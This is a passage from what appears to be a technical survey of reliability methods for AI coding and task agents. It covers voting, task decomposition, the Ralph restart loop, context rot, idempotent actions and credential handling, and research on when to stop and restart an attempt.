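Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives each agent slightly more to do. The harness first requests a single move several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they differ, it requests sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current board and some from the previous one, and uses them to take a lead-by-3 vote on the disputed move. A model that continues playing can detect that its board no longer makes sense. With this method, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run from n = 13 to n = 16 and in 80% of runs at n = 17. It used about five times as many tokens as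 plain voting on the smaller puzzles and 21 times as many at n = 17, where the first replies often agreed on a wrong move and the harness had to collect 70 single-move replies.

### Less regular work

Tax decisions are closer to ordinary office work, though still easy to score. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) used 40 invented cross-border sales to test how finely to divide a job. Each sale required five decisions, including which country's value-added tax applied and whether the customer rather than the seller had to account for it. Santos kept the model, tools and reply formats fixed and changed only how many agents shared the decisions. A single agent under a coordinating program got 72% of cases right and five agents got 77%, while the two intermediate arrangements both got 83%.

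The single agent usually made its first mistake in choosing the country, while the five agents usually made theirs in the last decision, which depends on all the others. Splitting the job made the early decisions easier and the final one harder. This result is only suggestive, because the lead over five agents fell short of the threshold Santos had set in advance. An ordinary single agent with the same token budget as the divided system scored 6.5 points below the best arrangement, a gap that could be due to chance.

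Santos also introduced faults on purpose. Every arrangement tolerated timeouts and the loss of a shared tool. The single agent under the coordinator scored 16 points higher with restarts than without any fault, perhaps because a restart gave it a second try. An invented record in the correct format did more harm, lowering accuracy in every arrangement. The drop was largest in the most finely divided ones, where agents depend on records from others. A rule like MAKER's, which discards malformed replies, would have let this record through.

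Strong models can also solve some chains in a single call. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, each of which needed the answer to the one before. The model solved 65 chains in a single call each. It solved all 70 when the harness presented one problem at a time, with only the earlier answer it needed, and had the model check each result. This took more than 16 calls per chain and about two and a half times as much input text as the single call. When the harness sent the whole history with every problem, the model solved 67 chains and used 11 times as much input as when it received only the needed answer.

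### Mistakes in the split itself

A person or a model has to divide the task into stages, and checks on each stage can miss a mistake in that division. Suppose one agent writes code that stores email addresses in lower case, and another writes login code that compares them with exactly what the visitor types. Both pieces of code can pass their own tests, but a visitor who types a capital letter can't log in. Retrying either stage doesn't help, because each did what its instructions required. If one plan in ten has a flaw like this, checking within stages can't raise the success rate above 90%.

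Estimates of how often plans are to blame vary widely. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18–29% of failures in several multi-agent systems to the agents that plan and hand out work. Many of these errors came from splitting the task badly and became visible only when later work failed. In *Multi²* (2026), wrong sub-goals explained only 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of task in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. The studies don't contradict each other, because chores divide into fairly obvious parts and the 18–29% also includes choosing the wrong agent and coordinating badly. In both studies, most failures came from the agents carrying out the work.

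A good plan also depends on which model will carry it out. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trained a planning model to break puzzles into sub-goals that suited the model solving them. Each puzzle required writing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The pair solved 42% of puzzles from an outside collection, compared with 33% when the planner was trained in the ordinary way. In the main tests, the planner trained to suit its solver matched the reference plans less often than the ordinary one, so grading planners by their similarity to those plans would have favored the worse planner.

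Adding stages can also cause problems. *LAGO* (2026) reports that training a planner to produce smaller, more easily checked sub-tasks fixed some failures but caused others. With no splitting, the system solved only four fewer tasks out of 50. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that on benchmarks whose steps depend heavily on one another, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, groups of agents were much more likely than single agents to get stuck waiting for each other.

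*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal to use splitting and voting in business systems, notes that under a fixed plan an early failure spreads to every stage that depends on it. A harness can reduce this risk by planning later stages only after it has the results of earlier ones, but it has to detect the failure first.

Agents can also vote on the plan itself. In a small experiment, MAKER's developers had some agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and others vote on the proposals, then repeated this on the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. However, a wrong product is easy to detect, and there are well-known ways to split a multiplication. For the account system, the operator would still need a test that registers a visitor on the finished site, logs them out and logs them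 in again with a capital letter in the address.

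## Keeping progress and undoing damage when an attempt is discarded

Working in stages saves effort only if each new agent can find what earlier ones finished, and if failed attempts leave nothing behind that spoils later work. The best-known arrangement for coding agents uses a few text files and Git, a program that stores versions of a project.

### The Ralph loop

The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley named his method after Ralph Wiggum, a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives its simplest form as one line of shell script:

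`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The script sends a prompt file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and starts again with the same prompt. Nothing in one agent's context reaches the next. Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED, and his prompts take each agent through the same steps:

1. The agent reads the specifications, which Huntley prepared in a long conversation with a model, and `fix_plan.md`, a list of unfinished work in order of priority.
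2. It picks the most important item and searches the code for it, because agents sometimes overlooked existing code and wrote it a second time.
3. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part.
4. If the tests pass, it updates the plan, commits the changes (saves them as a new version in Git) and pushes them to a shared server.
5. It exits, and the script starts a fresh agent.

Later agents can't see the reasoning behind earlier work, so Huntley has each agent write down why a test matters, next to the test. An agent that works out the right command for running the compiler adds it to another file. Huntley insists on one item per loop but relaxes the rule as a project matures, and he asks for ten items in his published prompt for CURSED.

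Huntley often deletes the plan and has the loop write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. Mistakes in the specifications are more serious. His specifications defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which he noticed only after a month. Starting fresh agents could not have fixed this while they all read the same file.

Some mornings, Huntley found that the code no longer compiled and had to choose between writing new prompts to rescue it and running `git reset --hard`, which returns the project's files to a saved version. His agents tag each version that builds and passes its tests, so he has good versions to return to. He recommends the loop for new projects and expects it to get them about 90% done, but says he would never use it on existing code.

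### Why each agent starts with an empty context

Huntley had about 170,000 tokens of context and found that results got worse as an agent used more of it, a problem developers call "context rot". Xia, Wang and colleagues studied it in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), using four large open models that searched for answers to hard questions. In 58.2% of its runs on the BrowseComp benchmark, one model, GLM-4.7, either gave up or gave a wrong answer that it said it was unsure of, usually long before its context was full. Telling it to keep searching lowered this rate only to 57.8%. When the model instead summarized its context at 32,000 tokens, the rate fell to 1.4% and accuracy rose from 34% to 49%. These runs made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain came from searching for longer.

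Among runs of similar length, those with more failed searches in their context were more likely to end in one of these two ways. Hard questions also cause more failed searches, which may explain part of the link, but the same failures were common on questions the model usually answered correctly.

Newer models can also get stuck. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program from a reference version. The researchers let that session continue and started two fresh ones from the same code. Over the next hour, the old session devoted 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program to syntax highlighting and passed no more hidden tests than before. The fresh sessions looked at many more features and passed more hidden tests within half an hour. On two other projects, however, the old session kept improving, and a fresh session's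 early lead was only about half a point.

Clearing an agent's context can also remove information it needs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly older or small models artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the models had the full history, and by half when they had a shortened one. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarize the full history failed, leaving agents with only a short fragment of it. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Even a successful summary can lose something important. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary made in the middle of a search erased four facts that the agent had already verified.

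These results are consistent if the effect of restarting depends on what the context contains and not only on its length. Ralph gives each agent a small job and keeps the necessary information in files, so little is lost when it starts afresh. Restarting partway through a calculation that depends on twenty earlier results loses a lot unless the harness passes those results on.

The choice also depends on the model. Anthropic distinguishes a reset, in which a fresh agent starts from a handoff file, from compaction, in which the same agent continues with a summary of its earlier work. Resets add delay and use more tokens. Compaction alone didn't stop Sonnet 4.5 from finishing early, but it was enough for Opus 4.5.

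### Agents that repeat a call they have just seen fail

Most harnesses add a failed tool call and its error message to the context, assuming the model will avoid the mistake next time. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this on six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Each model had four possible calls, and the study measured the probability of each call before and after one had failed. On average, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

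To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the harness had recorded the call. Most of the effect remained. He attributes 83% of the effect to the model's tendency to copy the text of the call from its context, and little to any misunderstanding of the error. More detailed error messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference.

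Deleting a failed call from the context before retrying can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan tested a model with half a billion parameters on 24 tasks using several harnesses. With the ordinary harness, 31% of the model's failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures, compared with 80% when the harness deleted each failure from the context. The model always chose the most probable next token, so restoring the context from before a mistake made it produce the same mistake again. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong reduced repeats to 16%, and blocking the exact text of failed calls reduced them to 8%, but neither change helped the model complete more tasks.

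The models were far smaller than those people use for serious coding, and the larger ones in each family copied less. They also ran without randomness, which most agents have to some degree. Still, a completely clean restart probably won't help a model that runs with little or no randomness. The new context has to differ, for example by including a note that describes the failure without quoting the failed call.

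### Loops that stay inside one session

Anthropic's plugin for its Claude Code agent works differently from Huntley's script. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin intercepts the agent's exit and sends it the prompt again, keeping the changed files and Git history. Anthropic presents this as a way for the agent to learn from test failures and its previous attempts.

Users of the original loop objected that the plugin also keeps the conversation from one round to the next. Wojcik examined the plugin's code in *I mostly stopped using Ralph* and pointed out that a bad assumption from the second round is still in the context in the seventh. With the original script, each agent sees only what is on disk. Dex (2026) argues in *A Brief History of Ralph* that the plugin is built as if Ralph were a way to run an agent forever, when its purpose is to divide work among independent contexts.

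Neither critic ran a controlled comparison, and the nearest evidence doesn't favor Ralph. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of loop on long programming projects. Ralph completed 7.8% of them. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running in a mode that keeps pursuing one goal across a long session, completed 17.6% and 20.6%. A Claude system that hands work to agents with narrower contexts did best, with 24.1%. These figures compare whole products, and some percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the benchmark's 112 tasks, which suggests that not every loop ran on the same set. The best system also used many fresh contexts, so the results don't show that fresh contexts are harmful, but they do suggest that a fresh context is not enough by itself.

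Wojcik also mostly stopped using the script himself. After running 50 rounds overnight, he disliked the result and couldn't tell what needed fixing. He now uses the unattended loop only for jobs that leave little to interpret, such as updating a project's dependencies.

### What to reset and what to keep

Resetting the files is only part of discarding an attempt. An agent working on the website's login code might register a test visitor and then fail. If that visitor remains in the test database, the next agent's registration test may fail because the email address is already in use. Running `git reset --hard` won't remove the visitor, because the database is outside Git. The command also leaves behind new files that Git isn't tracking.

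| Item | When an attempt is discarded | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Delete it | Only inside the attempt |
| Workspace | Restore the last accepted version | In a container that the harness can replace |
| Test data | Restore a saved copy | In a separate database for each attempt |
| Credentials | Revoke them and issue new ones | Outside the workspace |
| Task record | Keep it, and mark the failed item as unfinished | In versioned files or a database |
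| Log | Keep all of it | Outside both the container and the harness |

A failed attempt's context and workspace should be discarded together, unless the operator deliberately passes on its edits. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) shows what can happen when the two don't match. An agent read a shop's settings file, which offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Something outside the agent's view then lowered the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relied on its old reading and answered that shipping wasn't free. A harness that restores old files but keeps the conversation creates the same problem, because the agent remembers edits that no longer exist.

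Credentials need separate treatment because an agent can use them to make changes that a reset can't undo. Anthropic keeps them out of the container where the agent's code runs. When the harness creates a container, it uses an access token to copy the project and set up Git, so the agent can push changes without handling the token. For other services, a separate program fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the call. Apache Magpie goes further with a Ralph-style loop that blocks `git push` and is meant to run without credentials for changing the shared project. Work from a bad attempt therefore stays local until someone else publishes it, whereas Huntley's loop can publish such work as soon as its tests pass.

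*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends that the task record include decisions and objections along with the plan and specification. Huntley's agents commit the plan together with the code, so a reset returns both to the same point. The reset also erases anything the failed agent added to the plan since the last commit, so a warning for the next agent has to be stored elsewhere.

The log should contain every action, including the mistakes, but a fresh agent shouldn't read all of it, since that would bring back the old context. In Anthropic's system, an agent can request selected parts, such as the few events before a particular action. An operator can also use the log to find out which emails a failed attempt sent.

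### Resuming after a crash

A checkpoint is a saved state from which work can continue. Each of Huntley's commits is a checkpoint for the project's files. Durable execution saves progress more finely by recording the result of every step as it finishes. After a crash, the harness reruns its program from the beginning, but it reads the saved result of each completed step instead of repeating it. It starts new work at the first step without a saved result.

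For example, a customer-service agent might decide on a $40 refund, make the payment and then email the customer. If the harness crashes before sending the email, its replacement reads the decision and the payment from the record and sends only the email. The record has to include the model's replies as well as the tool results, because a model asked a second time might decide on $60, which would not match the payment.

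Durable execution protects an attempt from failures in the systems that run it. It doesn't help when the agent itself has made a bad decision, because replaying the record restores that decision too. The operator then needs a checkpoint from before the mistake, or a new attempt. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made, and an agent that starts with no record of the payment may make it again.

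Even a careful record can miss a completed step. The harness might crash after the bank makes the payment but before saving the result. The replacement would then find no result and repeat the payment.

### Payments, messages and deletions

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but adding $40 to a balance is not. Idempotent actions can still be irreversible. Deleting a particular photograph twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but a restart will not bring it back.

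An idempotency key makes some other actions safe to repeat, if the receiving service supports such keys. The key is a label that the harness sends with a request, such as "refund for order 118". The service stores the key, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the first result without issuing a second refund.

The harness can also check the outside state before it retries. After a refund request times out, for example, it can query the payment service to see whether the refund exists. If it does, the harness moves on; otherwise, it retries with the same key. The result may be unclear because a service can take a while to show a recent change, in which case the harness should wait and check again. The check has to cover the whole result, since an invoice might exist but lack an amount.

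*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested keys and checks together in 300 simulated runs. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The researchers introduced timeouts after successful actions, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicting changes. The probability of a timeout was 35% at the highest fault level. One version of the agent only retried after errors, while the other used keys and checked first. Each version ran each task 25 times at each fault level.

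| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates: simple retries | Runs with duplicates: keys and checks | Success: simple retries | Success: keys and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

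Duplicates fell in every setting, though on the customer task the reductions at the low and medium fault levels narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Much of the problem doesn't show up in the success rates. With simple retries at the highest fault level, the agent recorded the invoice correctly in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%. With keys and checks, a fifth of runs at that level still contained a duplicate.

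Checking seems to have mattered more than retrying. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for one that did both and about 58% for one that simply retried. Mansoor and colleagues used only one small model, and they told the simple-retry agent to retry without checking, so the results probably overstate the benefit over a more cautious agent.

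Their method for making keys also needs a change to work for disposable agents. It combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. A replacement agent may have a new identity, start an hour later or word the welcome message differently. Any of these differences would produce a new key, and the customer would get a second message. The harness should instead make the key from details of the task, such as the order number and the word "refund", so that every attempt uses the same key.

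Neither keys nor checks help if the first action was wrong. A key can prevent a second refund to the wrong customer, but it can't recover the first. The agent can apologize for a mistaken email but can't unsend it, and only a backup can restore deleted data. The safest arrangement is to keep such actions out of the attempt. The agent writes a proposed refund or message to a file, the verifier checks it, and a separate program with its own credentials carries it out once. A failed attempt then leaves a rejected draft, and the customer receives nothing until a draft passes. For deletions, the program can first hide the data and erase it days later, which gives people time to notice a mistake the verifier missed.

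## Deciding when to stop an attempt and start again

Once an attempt can be discarded safely, the harness needs a rule for when to discard it. If the agent has finished, the harness can use the verifier's result. The decision is harder while the agent is still running. After forty minutes on the login bug, the agent may be one edit away from the answer, or it may have misread the code in the first minute and never recover. Stopping it frees the remaining time and money for a new attempt but gives up the chance that the current one would succeed.

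### Restarts in randomized algorithms

Computer scientists studied this choice long before language models. A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices and always returns a correct answer, but takes longer on some runs than on others. Suppose one finishes in one minute half the time and in 1,000 minutes the other half. Without restarts, it takes 500.5 minutes on average. An operator who restarts any run that hasn't finished after one minute needs two runs on average, so the average time falls to two minutes.

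Restarts help here because a run that hasn't finished early is unlikely to finish soon. If the chance of finishing in the next minute stayed constant, a new run would be no better than the old one. If the chance rose over time, as it does when every run has to work through the same long list of steps, a restart would throw away progress.

Suppose an operator restarts any run that hasn't finished after c minutes, and let F(c) be the probability that a run finishes in that time. The average total time is the average length of a run, counting stopped runs as c minutes, divided by F(c). In *Optimal speedup of Las Vegas algorithms*, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) proved that if the operator knows the distribution of completion times, always using the cutoff that minimizes this ratio gives the lowest possible average total time. For some algorithms the best cutoff is infinite, which means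 never restarting.

"Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms" also gives a schedule for an operator who knows nothing about the distribution of completion times. The runs last 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, and so on. After every two runs of one length, the schedule adds a run twice as long. If restarting at the best fixed cutoff takes L units on average, this schedule takes at most a constant multiple of L × log L on average, and no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee slower growth.

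An agent can finish with a wrong answer, so an attempt should count as finished only when its result passes the verifier. The operator also has a limited budget, and so wants the best chance of getting a passing result within that budget rather than the shortest average time to get one. The guarantee of Luby and colleagues doesn't cover this case.

### Two tasks that need opposite rules

No single fixed cutoff, such as 10 model calls per attempt, is always best when the total budget is limited, for example to 30 calls. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) proves this with two simple distributions of completion times.

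- On one task, every attempt succeeds on call 11. Three attempts of 10 calls all fail, while a single uninterrupted attempt always succeeds.
- On another task, an attempt succeeds on call 10 with probability 40% and otherwise never succeeds. A single uninterrupted attempt succeeds 40% of the time, but three attempts of 10 calls succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

The same construction works for any cutoff that fits into the budget at least twice. After ten calls without a success, a harness that has only the clock and the verifier's verdict cannot tell the two tasks apart. To choose well, it also needs records of earlier attempts or some evidence from the current one.

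Records of completion times give a direct rule. Suppose an attempt has used c calls without success and b calls remain. Restarting is better when

F(b) > (F(c + b) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

With b calls left in the budget, restarting is better if a new attempt is more likely to succeed within those calls than the current attempt is, given that it hasn't yet. As the budget runs down, a new attempt has fewer calls in which to succeed, so restarting becomes less worthwhile unless the current attempt's chance of success falls even faster.

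### What a failure alarm is worth

A monitor that watches the agent's behavior might do better than a clock. It could be a small model that reads the agent's latest steps and raises an alarm when it predicts failure. Developers often grade such monitors by how many of their predictions are right, but this doesn't determine whether acting on an alarm will help. Jain and Vedam derive the gain from four probabilities, all for one task and one moment in the attempt:

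- q is the probability that the current attempt would succeed if left alone.
- p is the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget.
- t is the true-alarm rate, the share of attempts heading for failure that the alarm stops.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of attempts heading for success that the alarm stops.

A fraction (1 − q)t of all attempts are failures that the alarm catches. They had no chance of success, and a restart gives them a chance of p, so together they add (1 − q)tp. A fraction qf are successes that the alarm stops by mistake. Each was certain to succeed and now succeeds only with probability p, so together they lose qf(1 − p). The alarm doesn't affect the other attempts. The change in the success rate is therefore

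gain = (1 − q)tp − qf(1 − p)

Suppose that half of attempts would succeed if left to finish, and that an alarm stops 90% of the attempts that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Out of 100 attempts, it stops 45 that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded, and the operator restarts all 50. If fresh attempts never succeed, the operator loses 5 successes. If they succeed 10% of the time, 5 restarts work and the operator breaks even. If they succeed 80% of the time, 40 restarts work, and the total rises from 50 successes to 85. The alarm is 90% accurate in all three cases, but the result ranges from a loss of 5 successes to a gain of 35.

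The gain is positive when

p > qf / ((1 − q)t + qf)

The right side is the share of stopped attempts that would have succeeded anyway. An operator can therefore judge an alarm by comparing that share with the success rate of the replacement attempts.

Even a perfect alarm, which catches every failure and never stops a success, raises the success rate by only (1 − q)p, where q is the chance that the original attempt succeeds and p is the chance that a restart does. On a hopeless task p is zero, so stopping early saves money but doesn't raise the success rate. The gain is also small on easy tasks, because q is close to 1 and few attempts fail.

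The formula also assumes that a fresh attempt is equally likely to succeed whether the alarm was right or wrong. This is reasonable for repeated attempts at one task. Across many tasks, alarms tend to occur on the hard ones, where fresh attempts fail too, so using an average p can overstate the benefit of restarting.

### The same cutoff on two models

Jain and Vedam then measured restarts in 194 runs on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. After every action, a program outside the agent's workspace copied the agent's changes into a clean project and ran hidden tests. This showed on which call each attempt first reached a correct patch, even if the agent carried on. They first had two models each make five 30-call attempts at each of seven issues, then used the recorded completion times to work out what shorter attempts would have achieved with the same 30 calls.

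OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had an estimated success rate of 82.86% with uninterrupted attempts. Restarting after 16 of the 30 calls raised this to 85.14%, but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate from 68.57% to 26.29%. Luna never needed more than 16 calls to succeed, while DeepSeek's quickest success took at least 19 calls on four of the seven issues. The restart schedules of Luby and colleagues did worse with both models, scoring between 46% and 67% with Luna and solving nothing with DeepSeek, because none of their runs was long enough for DeepSeek to succeed.

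Luna's small gain came from a single attempt. Only six of its 35 attempts hadn't solved their issue after 16 calls, and five of those were on an issue Luna never solved. The sixth was on an issue Luna solved in its other four attempts, each within nine calls, so a restart looked likely to succeed.

The gain also disappeared on new issues. On seven of them, all 35 attempts succeeded within 15 calls, so the cutoff would not have stopped any of them. On five harder ones, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, on call 23, and the cutoff would have stopped it. Over all 19 issues, restarting after 16 calls made Luna 0.2 points worse, a difference well within the margin of error. The study is small and covers only one code library, so it is weak evidence about the average value of restarts, but it does show that a cutoff tuned on one model can badly hurt another's results.

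Restarting seemed to help when a run had already ended in failure. In longer attempts at four hard issues, 17 of 20 runs ended because the agent made three invalid tool calls in a row. Starting again at that point raised the estimated success rate from 5% to 9% with the same total of 60 calls. Both estimates depend on a single success, but the case for restarting here doesn't need much evidence, because a run that has already ended can no longer succeed.

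### What an agent's first steps reveal

In a much larger study, *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of failure in the agent's behavior. They used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, covering four combinations of model and harness. Because many tasks had several attempts, they could measure how often a predictor gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed attempt at the same task. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

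After 20,000 tokens, the predictors got about 50% in all four settings. A small language model trained to compare successes and failures on the same task also got 50%. By then, 88% of runs in the largest collection had already executed tests, and a third had edited code. The score rose to 54% at 40,000 tokens and 56% at 60,000, but only 23% of runs were still going at 60,000.

The same predictors looked more useful when they were used to compare runs on different tasks, because some tasks are much harder than others. A predictor based only on how often other attempts had solved each task ranked a success above a failure 97% of the time across the whole collection, even though it could not distinguish between attempts at the same task. A monitor can therefore score well overall by learning which tasks are hard. That may help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is less useful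 for deciding when to restart, because the new agent gets the same hard task.

Srinivasan and colleagues also used the recordings to simulate restarts. They stopped a run after 20,000 tokens and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts shared one token limit, so with a limit of 75,000 the replacement had 55,000. When they stopped the lowest-scoring half of the runs, the success rate fell from 46.2% to 41.5% in one setting and from 28.7% to 20.7% in another. Restarts also used more tokens, because the new agent had to explore the code again.

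The researchers varied the token limit, the threshold for stopping and the way of choosing runs. Considering both success and token use, continuing was better in 216 of 224 configurations. Seven others were exact ties, and in the last one restarting raised success by less than a hundredth of a point but used more tokens. This total overstates the case for continuing, because half of the configurations had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, and at least 91% of runs needed more tokens than a replacement would have had left under those limits. But continuing was also better in 111 of the 112 configurations with higher limits.

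Using the predictor raised the success rate by up to 2 points compared with stopping runs at random. Almost all of this gain came from not interrupting runs on easy tasks, where random stopping cut off runs that were about to succeed. Choosing between attempts at the same task changed the success rate by only −0.1 to +0.2 points. A developer who tests a monitor only against random restarts could therefore report a gain from a policy that does worse than never restarting.

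### Offering the old edits to a new attempt

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got a better result by keeping part of the stopped attempt. Their monitor is a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. Attempts can last 100 steps, and the monitor can't raise an alarm before step 20. The operator chooses how many attempts that would have succeeded the monitor may stop by mistake, and the researchers set its threshold to match.

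After an alarm, the same model starts again with a new budget, a clean copy of the code and an empty context. The harness also saves the old attempt's edits as a patch, which the new agent can inspect, apply or remove. In the instructions, the researchers tell the agent that the edits may be right, incomplete or mistaken, and that it should reproduce the bug before trying them. They decided against including a written summary of the old attempt because they had noticed that long summaries led the new agent to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

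This is a warm restart, which the researchers compared with a cold restart after the same alarms. The open model Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without restarts. With a target false-alarm rate of 25%, cold restarts raised this to 66.8% and warm restarts to 71.8%.

The percentages come from 500 test runs, of which the alarm stopped 194. Without the alarm, 114 of the stopped runs would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

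| Kind of restart | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | +1 run |
| With the old edits on offer | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | +26 runs |

Of the 25-run advantage, 15 runs came from losing fewer successes and 10 from rescuing more failures, so the old edits helped most when the alarm stopped a run that would have succeeded. The break-even rule also fits the cold restarts closely. About 41% of the stopped runs would have succeeded if left alone, and 42% of the cold replacements succeeded, so restarting cold gained almost nothing.

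An attempt that the monitor stops by mistake may already contain the right fix. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested every version of the code that agents produced on similar tasks. Among runs that ever reached a correct patch, the agent's first edit was correct in 38–82%, depending on the model and benchmark. A cold restart would discard such a patch, but a warm restart can find, check and submit it.

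The timing of the handover also matters, because a patch taken in the middle of a repair can be worse than either the old code or the finished fix. Wang and colleagues let the old agent make its next edit after the alarm, then took the patch once five steps had passed without another edit. With this wait, restarts lost 8.8% of the runs that would have succeeded if the alarm hadn't stopped them, compared with 18.8% when the patch was taken immediately.

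Waiting also gave the warm restarts more computation. They used 43.8% more tokens than running each attempt once, compared with 18.2% more for the cold restarts, so the comparison was uneven. The study also didn't compare them with letting every attempt finish and running a second one when the first failed its check. On the two other models in the restart tests, offering the edits raised the success rate by 3 to 4 points. The cold restarts gained less, but the difference could be due to chance for each model separately.

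### Budgets, timing and edits

The cold restarts in the two larger studies behaved much as the differences between the experiments would predict, although the studies seem to conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues made both attempts share one token limit, so a replacement that needed 60,000 tokens failed if only 55,000 were left, even though it would have succeeded as a first attempt. Wang and colleagues gave the new attempt its own budget. If early behavior doesn't help predict which attempts at a task will fail, replacing one attempt with another that has a full budget should leave the success rate about the same and use more compute. Their cold restarts on Qwen3.6-27B had this result.

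Their alarms also came later, at step 20 at the earliest and only after repeated warnings from the monitor. A later alarm is based on more evidence, and by then the agent is more likely to have made edits worth saving. If the replacement shares the first attempt's budget, waiting for clearer signs of failure leaves fewer tokens for the replacement. If the replacement gets a new budget, waiting increases the total number of tokens the operator uses.

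The cold restarts help separate these explanations because they followed the same alarms as the warm ones. On Qwen3.6-27B, later decisions and a new budget together added 0.2 points. The old edits, and the extra steps needed to complete them, added another 5 points. Nearly all of the benefit on this model therefore came from what was carried over from the old attempt.

Inherited edits don't always help. Jain and Vedam tested a different warm restart, which made the new agent continue in the old workspace. After three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness cleared the conversation, kept all the edits and gave the new agent the original issue with a short list of changed files. None of the 20 attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. Luna almost never solved these tasks, so any restart had little chance of helping. But the new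 agent also started with edits that might be wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the old patch disabled until the agent had examined the bug.

### Restarts at measured points

An attempt may already be doomed at an early stage, even if early signals barely distinguish it from the others. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the chance of success at many points in 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, all on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. They restored the project to its state at each point, resumed the agent from there at least eight times, and counted how often it succeeded. This required about 331 continuations per run.

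The researchers compared these results with how often a fresh attempt succeeded within the steps left in a 100-step budget. In 30 of the 47 runs, they found a point, on average step 7, at which restarting looked at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They then ran eight real cold restarts for each of these 30 runs, using only the remaining steps. Of the 240 restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with a predicted 45% for restarting and an estimated 26% for continuing.

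In 13 of the 30 runs, the chosen restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same, so the apparent advantage of restarting came from noise in the estimates. When run live, 26% of those restarts succeeded, about the same as the estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, 49% of restarts succeeded, compared with 25% for continuing. In one run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, no continuation succeeded after step 19, but seven of eight fresh attempts did.

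A cold restart with a shared budget can therefore be well worthwhile if the harness can identify when to restart. The 24-point gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked points where their estimate for continuing happened to be low. They also used only runs already known to have failed, so no restart could discard a run that would have succeeded.

Running hundreds of continuations to decide whether to stop one agent is impractical, and the rules in the study that needed less computation did worse than never restarting. In calculations from the recorded runs, restarting every attempt at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 points. Shen and colleagues also used four language models to find the first mistake in each run. Restarting at the steps the models identified lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points. The two newest models found a mistake in eight of ten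 successful runs, so a harness that relied on them would have restarted all eight.

These measurements may explain why failure is hard to see early. In 35 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell most at or before its first edit, usually while it was reading code. The agent read a file and settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. This was hard to spot at the time because an agent with the right explanation might have read the same file, and the test that exposed the mistake failed only later.

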